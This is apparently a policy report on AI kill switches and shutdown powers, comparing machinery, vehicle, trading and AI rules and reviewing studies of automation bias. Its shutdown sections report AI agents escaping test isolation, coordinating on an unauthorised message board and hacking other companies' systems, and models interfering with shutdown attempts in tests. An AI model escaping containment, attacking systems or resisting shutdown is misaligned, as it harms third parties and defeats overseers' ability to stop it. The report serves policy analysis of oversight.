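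Regulation 185 relies less than Regulation 157 on pass-or-fail tests and more on safety management, in-service monitoring and the "safety case" (the manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe enough), according to a meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The rules set out when a vehicle must fall back to a "mitigated risk condition", but not how it gets there or where it ends up, according to draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under that guidance, the vehicle is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly in the lane, on the hard shoulder or in the nearest parking space.

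Some of this vagueness is sensible, because no single instruction suits both a lane-keeping car on a motorway, which has few places to stop, and a driverless taxi, which might be on a level crossing or outside a fire station. But the vagueness leaves more to the manufacturer's judgement and to the authority that examines it.

Officials were still working on the details in October. In one proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a road safety group worry that the current text could oblige a system to start handing over control whenever the user asks. They want the system to check first that the user is available to drive. The UK raised questions about what the mitigated risk condition means and about "remote termination", which disables automated driving until someone lifts the order. It also suggested possible requirements for what a vehicle does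 when expected remote support does not arrive.

The EU has had its own binding approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, so it does not need to wait for Regulation 185. A March 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, added technical requirements for automated valet parking.

### The red button and the machine that changes

Emergency stops are much older than AI governance frameworks. The EU's current Machinery Directive dates from 2006, and the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces it from 20 January 2027. Both require most machines to have at least one emergency stop that people can see clearly and reach quickly. Hand-held machines are exempt, as are machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

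An emergency stop button must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new dangers. A robot arm holding a heavy casting should not lose power and drop it. The international standard on emergency stops, ISO 13850, therefore allows either cutting power immediately or bringing the machine to a controlled stop and then cutting power.

After someone presses the stop button, the stop command must stay in force until someone deliberately releases it. Releasing it must allow a restart but not trigger one. This protects a worker who is still clearing a jam when a colleague resets the button. Article 14 of the AI Act provides for a stop in a safe state but has no such rule about restarting, so a vendor could design a recruitment tool that resumes sending queued rejections as soon as someone logs back in.

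The emergency stop must work in every operating mode. It may only back up other safeguards, so a manufacturer cannot leave off a guard because the machine has an emergency stop.

The new regulation adds duties for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, which covers control systems that keep learning. Such a machine may not act beyond its defined task and movement space, however its software changes. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The manufacturer must also enable the machine to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. If machine learning of this kind performs a safety function, an outside body must assess it before sale.

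An autonomous mobile machine, such as a driverless tractor, needs a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor enough information to see what the machine is doing and alerts them when a dangerous situation calls for intervention. The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or send it to a safe position, and only while able to see the area where it moves, directly or by camera. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive. Similarly, under Regulation 157, a car will not keep driving itself for long without an available driver.

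### How the rules compare

| | EU trading rules | UN Regulation 157 | EU Machinery Regulation | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Preset limits, or a decision by staff | Failure, a situation the system cannot handle, or an unavailable driver | Actual or impending danger | Mostly the overseer's judgement |
| Time limit | Cancel orders immediately; alerts within 5 seconds | At least 10 seconds for the driver, except in severe failures | As quickly as possible without new dangers | None for stopping |
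| Safe state | No unexecuted orders, and a plan for remaining positions | Standstill with hazard lights on | Stopped, with no automatic restart | Required but undefined |
| Testing | Before deployment, then yearly | Track and road tests before approval | Assessment before sale, by an outside body for some learning systems | Assessment before sale; standard on oversight unfinished |
| Responsibility | Designated person authorises deployment; compliance staff can reach the switch | Manufacturer, then driver | Manufacturer, with a supervisor for autonomous mobile machines | Provider, then people the deployer assigns |

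The older rules are not always exact. A machine builder has to interpret "as quickly as possible" much as an AI provider has to interpret "appropriate and proportionate". The main advantage of the older rules is that they cover cases where a human fails to act. A trading system disables itself at a limit, and a car stops if its driver is asleep. Under the AI Act, a recruitment tool may keep rejecting applicants while its overseer is away.

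Advisory frameworks are even vaguer. NIST's recommendation on deactivating AI systems leaves organisations to choose the threshold, the deadline and the test, partly because it has to suit hospitals as well as warehouses. The UN's driving rules support this explanation, since those for one function on one type of road contain a ten-second wait, while those for automated driving everywhere rely more on the manufacturer's safety case.

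### Where nothing can come to a standstill

A car with a fault is usually safer stopped than moving, although it can still be hit from behind. Housing benefit has no similarly safe fallback. Somebody is worse off whether the agency holds suspended payments or releases them, and a regulator cannot decide between the two using a physical measurement such as braking distance.

Trading has the same difficulty, though, and its rules are fairly precise. A firm that cancels every open order may still hold billions of dollars of shares that are losing value. The EU's rules therefore specify an operational state that anyone can verify and require a plan for what remains. A benefits law could likewise require that, when a model stops, payments continue for 14 days while a named official reviews the suspended claims. Legislators would have to decide openly how much fraud to tolerate for the sake of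 honest claimants, which may be one reason they tend to leave the matter to agencies.

A wrong suspension usually causes no harm until the next payment date, so the time limit can be in days.

Triggers are harder to set, although a sudden surge in outputs is easy to catch. If the housing-benefit model normally flags 150 claims a day, the agency could automatically block new suspensions once the count reaches 450. On the Monday when a faulty update produced 3,000 flags, evenly spread over eight hours, the block would have taken effect after 72 minutes. But if an update led the model to flag the wrong 150 people, the count would not change and the block would not take effect.

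Hiring shows how long that second kind of error can take to detect. Suppose the supermarket's tool normally rejects 40% of applicants, with or without gaps in their employment, and an update raises the figure to 60% for those with gaps. If 20 applicants with gaps apply each week, expected weekly rejections in that group rise from 8 to 12. A rule that stopped the tool whenever it rejected 12 or more of them in a week would miss the fault in about four weeks out of ten. It would also stop a sound tool by chance about once every 18 weeks. Waiting for more data would make the alarm more reliable, but a faulty tool would keep rejecting too many applicants in the meantime.

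Recruitment tools are also harder to test for approval than cars. A carmaker can put a dummy pedestrian on a track and see whether the car stops. Nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so an inspector has to use invented cases or argue about what the right decision was. The parts of the older rules that don't depend on a correct answer would transfer more easily. A law could require a recruitment tool to stop sending rejections when no trained reviewer is logged in, to hold the queue after a stop, and to stay off until a named person restarts it.

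## Can a government order an advanced AI model to be shut down?

The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model in the EU. In the United States, neither Congress nor California has passed a law that expressly lets officials order the shutdown of a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability), but both are considering proposals.

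American politicians use "kill switch" to mean both a developer's duty to be able to shut down its own model and a government's power to order the shutdown. If a law creates only the duty, the company still decides whether to act. A government that has the power without having imposed the duty may order a shutdown from a company that has never worked out how to halt thousands of copies running in several data centres. Both differ from the stop function for high-risk systems in the EU AI Act, which would let the benefits agency halt its own fraud model without affecting the vendor's other customers.

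### What SB 1047 meant by "full shutdown"

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement for AI developers in August 2024 as part of Senate Bill 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. It would have mainly covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly and to write down the conditions under which it would do so.

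A full shutdown meant stopping three things:

- the training of the model
- the model itself, wherever the developer controlled it
- any derivatives that the developer controlled, such as versions with extra training

Companies that rented out large computing clusters needed a similar ability to cut off a customer, which matters because many developers run their models on someone else's hardware. Developers also had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the bill did not require them to warn a hospital or power company before shutting down a model it used.

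Under SB 1047, only a judge could have ordered a shutdown. The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law and asked for an injunction.

Much of the opposition concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model they feared someone might later delete. The final text largely met this objection by covering only copies under the developer's control. But a developer could then comply in full while strangers went on running thousands of copies. Critics also worried that developers would be liable for what others did with modified versions, and would stop publishing weights to avoid the risk.

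In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not rely on either point about open weights.

### Reports instead of a switch

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover how the company responds to serious incidents. A company may include a shutdown procedure, but SB 53 does not mandate the full-shutdown ability that SB 1047 would have required.

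California's SB 53 does not give the state's emergency services office the power to have a model switched off, even if the office receives a report that the model is out of control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. They must tell law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident presents an imminent threat, according to the California State Assembly. The text from the California Legislature also covers assessments of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, and lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

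### California's order and recommendations of 2026

An incident at OpenAI changed the politics of shutdown orders. In July 2026, the company disclosed that hundreds of its AI agents had got around the controls isolating them from the internet during testing and exploited weaknesses in the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (China Daily, *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models*, 2026). The Santa Monica Daily Press opinion article *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026) cites an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which found that about 1,200 agents had shared an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

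A law that only let officials block a model's release would not have stopped these agents, because they were running in a test. A government power meant for such cases has to cover what companies do with models internally.

On 18 September, Newsom signed executive order N-9-26. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he told state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, including a way to require the kill switch he had vetoed two years earlier. The order did not itself require any company to install one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

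The Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on 18 November, after consulting four outside experts and the emergency services office. They bind nobody unless the legislature turns them into law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the proposals that bear on shutdown:

- Companies would develop verified risk-containment protocols to shut down their models if needed.
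- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

California would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, and the state could use its own shutdown power if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). In tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a demonstration is much better evidence than a written procedure.

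Officials can use an emergency power only if they hear of the emergency in time. The recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. That could still be too late for some incidents, such as the trading failure that lost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes, but it would give officials a chance to act during longer ones.

The state would also depend on outside auditors to check that the containment protocols work. AI companies currently hire their own auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The experts propose that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself. Two laws that Newsom had already signed, SB 813 on verification organisations and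 AB 1405 on a register of auditors, provide part of the legal basis for this, and his September order sped up both.

The cap on self-improvement would take effect earlier than a shutdown order, since officials could use it before any particular model had done harm. It is also harder to define, because AI already helps engineers write code and design experiments, and a rule has to distinguish that help from a model designing its successor. One recommendation would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Auditors can check that figure, though a company might count an experiment as human work when an engineer had only approved it.

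Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Legislators can propose bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that safety advocates also support the proposals. Anthropic welcomed the recommendations' contribution on independent evaluation, but that is not an endorsement of the shutdown power.

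### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three broad proposals on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California could still adopt its own shutdown power.

| | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act |
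|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy | Representative Trahan | Senator Schiff |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Department regulator | Commerce Department regulator |
| What triggers a block | Release seems unacceptably dangerous; emergency orders for "serious and immediate danger" | A dangerous model, without binding federal safety standards to measure it against | No approval, no release |
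| Status in early December 2026 | Discussion draft | Revised bill, not passed | Introduced, not passed |

SAFE AI comes closest to a true shutdown order. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". The Commerce Secretary would get this authority almost immediately, while most of the other measures would wait 18 months. The Secretary could therefore halt a model before the safety standards and testing regime existed, and those early orders would depend heavily on one official's judgement.

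The draft's counterpart to California's cap would also let CAISI, the department's AI centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capability and require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

MONITOR works as a licence, requiring a company to get approval before it releases a model. The government can therefore keep a model off the market by doing nothing, whereas under the other two proposals an official has to act. A licence is less useful against a model that turns out to be dangerous after approval or escapes during a test.

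A company may care as much about how long an order lasts and who can overturn it as about what triggers it. The outline's sponsors promise "due process", but their announcement sets no maximum length for an emergency order and no route of appeal. Under MONITOR, a refusal would presumably last until the company obtained approval. Unless a statute provides otherwise, US administrative law lets a company challenge a final agency order in federal court, which can set aside an arbitrary decision and suspend the order while it considers the case. But courts tend to give officials more room in an emergency, and because FRONTIER lacks binding standards, a judge would have less to test the official's reasoning against.

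In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill that deals only with the kill switch. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to China Daily. What appears to be the same bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

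It is uncertain whether any of these proposals will become law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. SAFE AI has one Republican sponsor, and the other two proposals have none. President Trump, who could veto any of them, has called fears about AI a "hoax".

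His administration still has some informal control over releases. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration has not published the framework behind it, so even which models it covers is unclear. Hashim and colleagues regard MONITOR as, in effect, a way to write that system into law.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. All providers of these models must document them. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses systemic risk. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

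A case could proceed as follows:

1. The Commission asks the provider for documents and information. A scientific panel can also alert it to a model that may pose a risk across the EU.
2. If the information is insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
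3. It may open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding and close the case.
4. Under Article 93, it can request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Restriction limits the model's availability, for example to certain customers. Withdrawal stops further supply. Recall goes furthest because it also applies to customers who already have the model.

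A provider that refuses the Commission's request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission cannot shut the model down itself, so a provider willing to pay the fine could leave it running, at least until the Commission took further action.

The test for using the power is loose. Article 93 requires only that a restriction, withdrawal or recall be "necessary and appropriate", and it sets no maximum duration. To demand measures against a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The provider has procedural rights, including the right to be given reasons and, normally, to be heard first. It can also challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it.

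These powers also concern the EU market, so a provider could withdraw a model from Europe and keep running it in California. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that exemption may soon matter. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the exemption covers such tests. The Commission could answer that an agent attacking a real company's servers is no longer just being tested, or that the incident casts doubt on related models already on sale. An investigation would not by itself restrict either company's models.

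### How dangerous is dangerous enough?

Critics of the American proposals first question what would trigger a shutdown. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off, and when that would be justified. "Serious and immediate danger" could describe a model that is helping someone make a weapon, or one that scored badly on a biology test but has no users yet.

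A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would set narrower conditions for blocking a model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

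The figures are less exact than they look, because the trigger as reported sets a size for the harm without a probability. Suppose evaluators think there is a 2% chance that a model will enable a $10 billion cyberattack this month. The expected loss is

0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million

The possible damage is ten times the threshold, but the expected damage is a fifth of it. A regulator could argue that the trigger was met, and the company could argue that it was not. The word "imminent" is also hard to apply, since an official may have good evidence that a model is dangerous without knowing when someone will misuse it.

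Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises the draft from the other side, arguing that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. The draft would also override some state AI laws, which might prevent California from adopting a broader power. Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" it had advocated since June. The company has an obvious interest in a narrow trigger, although that does not make one wrong.

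Supporters of a broader power can reply that no legislature will foresee every way a new model might fail, and that officials dealing with epidemics or unsafe aircraft also rely on generally worded powers. The comparison is reasonable, but aviation authorities have decades of accident data and agreed technical standards. A generally worded power would be easier to defend if the law required the regulator to publish more specific criteria within, say, six months.

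### Copies beyond the developer's reach

A shutdown order works best against a model that runs only on its developer's servers, as the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic do. The company can block access, stop the running copies and secure the weights. If it has published the weights, it can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to remove theirs, but it cannot reach a copy on a laptop in another country. It also cannot reach weights that a thief has taken or an AI agent has copied to an outside server.

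If 20,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them obey a recall, 200 people will still have copies. The people most likely to keep one may include those the recall was meant to stop.

A shutdown order could have worked against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running under OpenAI's control. Critics who call a shutdown power pointless therefore go too far, though others conclude that it will push users towards models that nobody can shut down. Supporters can also point to testing before release, which all three congressional proposals include in some form. For an open-weight model, that is the last moment when a government can reliably prevent its spread, so a regulator might set a stricter standard for publishing weights than for offering the same model as an online service. Fei-Fei Li's objection would then return in a different form, because researchers and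 small companies, which rely on open models, would lose access to some that never harmed anyone.

National borders also limit this power. A US shutdown order would not bind a Chinese developer outside the United States, and China has so far only announced plans for AI legislation.

### Could officials abuse it?

The power to order a shutdown would give a government great power over a company. A developer with $52 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 billion a week, so a mistaken order lasting one week could cost it as much as the damage threshold in Anthropic's draft. The mere threat of an order could be enough to make a company drop a lawsuit, change what its chatbot tells people about a politician, or give the government access it had refused.

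Supporters can reasonably answer that the power can be limited. California's panel would reserve it for companies that refuse to act, and Jacobs describes the federal version as "targeted". A legislature could go further and make each order expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it, require the official to publish reasons, and give the decision to someone the president or governor cannot easily dismiss.

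They can also argue that officials can intervene even without a statute. Under the federal framework that Conner describes, companies may already delay a model because the administration wants them to. Because the framework is unpublished, a company cannot easily show a court that officials departed from its criteria. A law with a stated trigger and a right of appeal could leave the government with less arbitrary power than it has now. But this depends on the drafting, because a law with a vague trigger and no time limit would give the informal system legal backing without restraining it.

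Getting a judge's approval before a shutdown order takes effect may take hours that an emergency does not allow, but a review afterwards cannot restore the customers a company lost in the meantime. The best compromise seems to be to let the order take effect at once and require a hearing within 48 or 72 hours, provided that the government has to prove its case at the hearing.

### When customers lose the model too

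Suppose the vendor of the housing-benefit model built it on a frontier model, and the government orders that frontier model shut down. The agency's fraud scores would stop within minutes, and so would every other customer's tools that rely on the model, perhaps including a hospital's triage software and a bank's payment checks. All of these customers would need a fallback plan at the same time, and their usual second supplier may not have the capacity to take them all.

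SB 1047 at least required developers to consider critical infrastructure. The governor's summary of the 2026 recommendations describes duties for developers and new powers for the state, but does not mention customers. A law could require developers to give critical services advance warning of a shutdown where possible, or to keep an older, safer version ready for them. It could also require critical services to rehearse working without the model.

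The AI Kill Switch Act includes throttling and suspension as well as shutdown, which suggests that an order might not have to stop every use of a model. If agents with internet access are the danger, an order could cut off those agents and leave a benefits agency's scoring tool running. This would work only if the developer had built the model's services so that it could stop one without the others, and if officials knew enough at the time to choose correctly. It would not help if the fault lay in the model itself, for example if someone had planted a hidden way to control it.

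Supporters can fairly argue that if a model is too important to switch off, that is a reason to have a shutdown power, because dependence will grow if nobody plans for an interruption. But this dependence will also make officials reluctant to use the power. A governor who knows that a shutdown order would also stop hospital software has much the same reason to hesitate as the benefits supervisor who knows that halting the fraud model would halt payments.

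The *Santa Monica Daily Press* article favours California's kill switch but argues that it should come with limits on what an AI system may do without asking. An agent that cannot reach a payment system or an outside network can do less damage before anyone decides to stop it. Singapore gives companies similar advice about their agents. Such limits also interrupt fewer innocent customers than a shutdown does, but they work only if the agent cannot get around them, and OpenAI's controls failed to isolate its agents.

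## Do overrides and fallbacks work when they are needed?

A person who can override an AI system may still fail to notice that it is wrong. In experiments, doctors and recruiters often accept bad advice and sometimes reject good advice. Child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania, however, often resisted faulty scores. There is less evidence on fallbacks, and most of it is discouraging. A few months after Polish doctors began working with AI, they found fewer growths without it than they had before. During a power cut in San Francisco, driverless cars stood in the road waiting for human help that came too slowly.

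### When the advice is wrong

Researchers can test whether people override an AI system by planting errors in its advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group saw accurate suggestions, and the other saw suggestions containing clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians in the group with flawed advice scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than those in the other group.

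These physicians probably had more AI training than most overseers under the EU AI Act will get, and they were free not to use the tool, so training and free choice do not seem to be enough to prevent over-reliance. The trial was small, though, and a doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order a test. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks, but its own trial, which used live conversations, also found signs of over-reliance.

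Experience helps people catch AI errors, but only to a degree. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that these figures do not carry over directly to practice, because the product was simulated. Hospitals would probably soon stop using a real product that was wrong 30% of the time. But rarer errors could be harder to catch, since a reader who has just seen 500 correct suggestions has little reason to doubt the next one.

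Some evidence is more favourable. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to look for a torn knee ligament in 200 MRI scans, once with AI and once without, at least 14 days apart. Their average accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it. They made 290 mistakes when using AI. In 132 of these, the clinician had diagnosed the case correctly alone but got it wrong after the AI gave a wrong answer.

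The AI misled clinicians 132 times, which accounts for 45.5% of the mistakes they made with it. Bauer cites this figure as an example of the AI Act's provision on automation bias failing. But the clinicians made about 1,000 mistakes without AI, and it corrected them 833 times, so they did much better with it despite the bias. When the AI contradicted a diagnosis that they had got right alone, they gave in about a quarter of the time. Clinicians using the AI also did better than the AI alone, which was right in about 91% of readings. In interviews afterwards, clinicians denied that the AI had misled them, which suggests that asking overseers whether they suffer from automation bias is a poor way to detect it.

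### Recruiters and biased recommendations

A biased recommendation is harder to catch than a misread scan, because each application may look fine on its own. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 people acted as applicants, adding up numbers under time pressure and playing a game about repaying a loan. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money based on how one of their choices had performed.

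Some professionals chose applicants without AI. Others used either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the generic AI's users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as the other group followed the fair AI. Professionals working without AI favoured women, those using the fair AI showed no such preference, and those using the generic AI discriminated against women. Italian applicants were also disadvantaged under the generic AI.

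Yet the professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI's overall grades for two applicants were two steps apart, the professionals chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion (a reluctance to take a machine's advice) rather than automation bias.

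Even weak influence can change who gets hired. If a tool leads recruiters to choose the man in 55% of evenly matched pairs of one man and one woman, 1,000 hires would include about 550 men and 450 women. A recruiter who makes 12 of those choices would pick 6.6 men on average instead of six, and would be unlikely to notice the difference.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a much stronger effect. In this US study, 528 participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates to interview for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The AI's recommendations influenced even some participants who thought them poor.

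Differences between the two experiments probably explain part of the gap. Wilson and colleagues made the candidates about equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by following the AI and could settle a close choice quickly. The professionals in the European study saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and they had money at stake. The worrying case for the supermarket chain with the recruitment tool is a recruiter who has many similar applications and very little time, which is closer to the experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

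### Hotline workers who resisted bad scores

The best-known evidence that people can catch a machine's errors at work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that a technical fault had given some cases the wrong score, and compared the recalculated scores with what the staff had done.

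The tool influenced staff decisions, which moved closer to its scores after the county introduced it. Staff had not been told about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Because the errors arose by accident in real work, the study avoids the artificial setting of a laboratory, but the researchers could not control which cases the fault affected. Staff who resisted these errors might also miss errors of another kind.

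The staff had information that the tool lacked. They had heard the caller's account and could look through the family's records themselves, so a score that made no sense given those facts stood out. A benefits caseworker who sees only the fraud score and a list of transactions has much less to compare the score with, and might do better after a five-minute call to the claimant.

### Why people follow, and why they override wrongly

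*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users tend to defer to AI more when an answer is hard to check, and that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong answers more often. An explanation from the AI does not reliably help, and can make users trust a wrong answer more.

Practice may not help much either if nobody tells people how their decisions turned out. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard a poor algorithm after several rounds, even with an explanation of how it worked. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained about a lack of feedback and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

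Employers also give staff reasons not to override a model. In the same interviews, professionals put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. A caseworker with 80 files to finish can accept an output with one click but has to justify an override.

An override can itself be a mistake. In the European experiment, some professionals rejected the fair AI's choice in favour of applicants who matched their own preferences. Even an unprejudiced caseworker can make outcomes worse by overriding flags, because most flags are correct.

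Suppose, as before, that 15 of the fraud model's 150 daily flags are wrong. One caseworker spots 80% of the wrong flags but also clears 10% of the correct ones:

0.8 × 15 = 12 good overrides

0.1 × 135 = 13.5 bad overrides

More than half of her overrides are mistakes. A more cautious colleague catches 60% of the wrong flags and clears only 3% of the correct ones, so he makes nine good overrides and about four bad ones. His overrides are right more often, but he leaves six innocent households without money each day, compared with three for her.

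Gaube and colleagues treat the decision to step in as a signal detection problem, in which an overseer collects clues and must decide how many justify intervening. A lower threshold catches more errors but creates more false alarms. Better clues can reduce both missed errors and false alarms, but choosing the threshold still means weighing claimants' unpaid rent against undetected fraud. An agency that leaves this choice to each caseworker will treat similar claimants differently.

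### Warning people or withholding the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the team that ran the Pakistani trial, tested a possible remedy. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. One group saw only the advice. The other group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a green, amber or red light based on the average rating from three other language models.

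The physicians who received the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small or large. A warning about the particular case seems more promising than a general reminder to be careful, because it shows a busy person where to look. But if all three models make the same mistake as the chatbot, the light will be green and the physician will get no warning.

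Another approach is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues found a range of uncertain scores in which the AI did more harm than good. They estimated from their existing results, without running a new trial, that withholding those answers would cut automation bias by 41.7%. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) studied a similar idea, in which a second model decides when to withhold a prediction. They were particularly concerned about patient groups for whom the first model is less accurate.

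If the benefits agency withheld the scores for some claims, the caseworker would have to assess those claims herself, which takes longer but keeps her in practice.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that a law relying on people to catch errors may do harm if they often fail to catch them. Green reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, others directed officials to keep their discretion, and others called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people were mostly unable to do what these policies required.

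His second, more serious conclusion is that a weak oversight rule can make a bad tool easier to adopt than it would be with no rule. Suppose an agency wants to use a tool that the public would not trust to decide alone. The policy permits the tool as long as a person oversees it, so the agency appoints someone. That person rarely catches the tool's errors, which go on harming people, but the agency can now point to a safeguard. When a scandal breaks, the caseworker who approved the file gets the blame, although other people chose the tool and set her workload.

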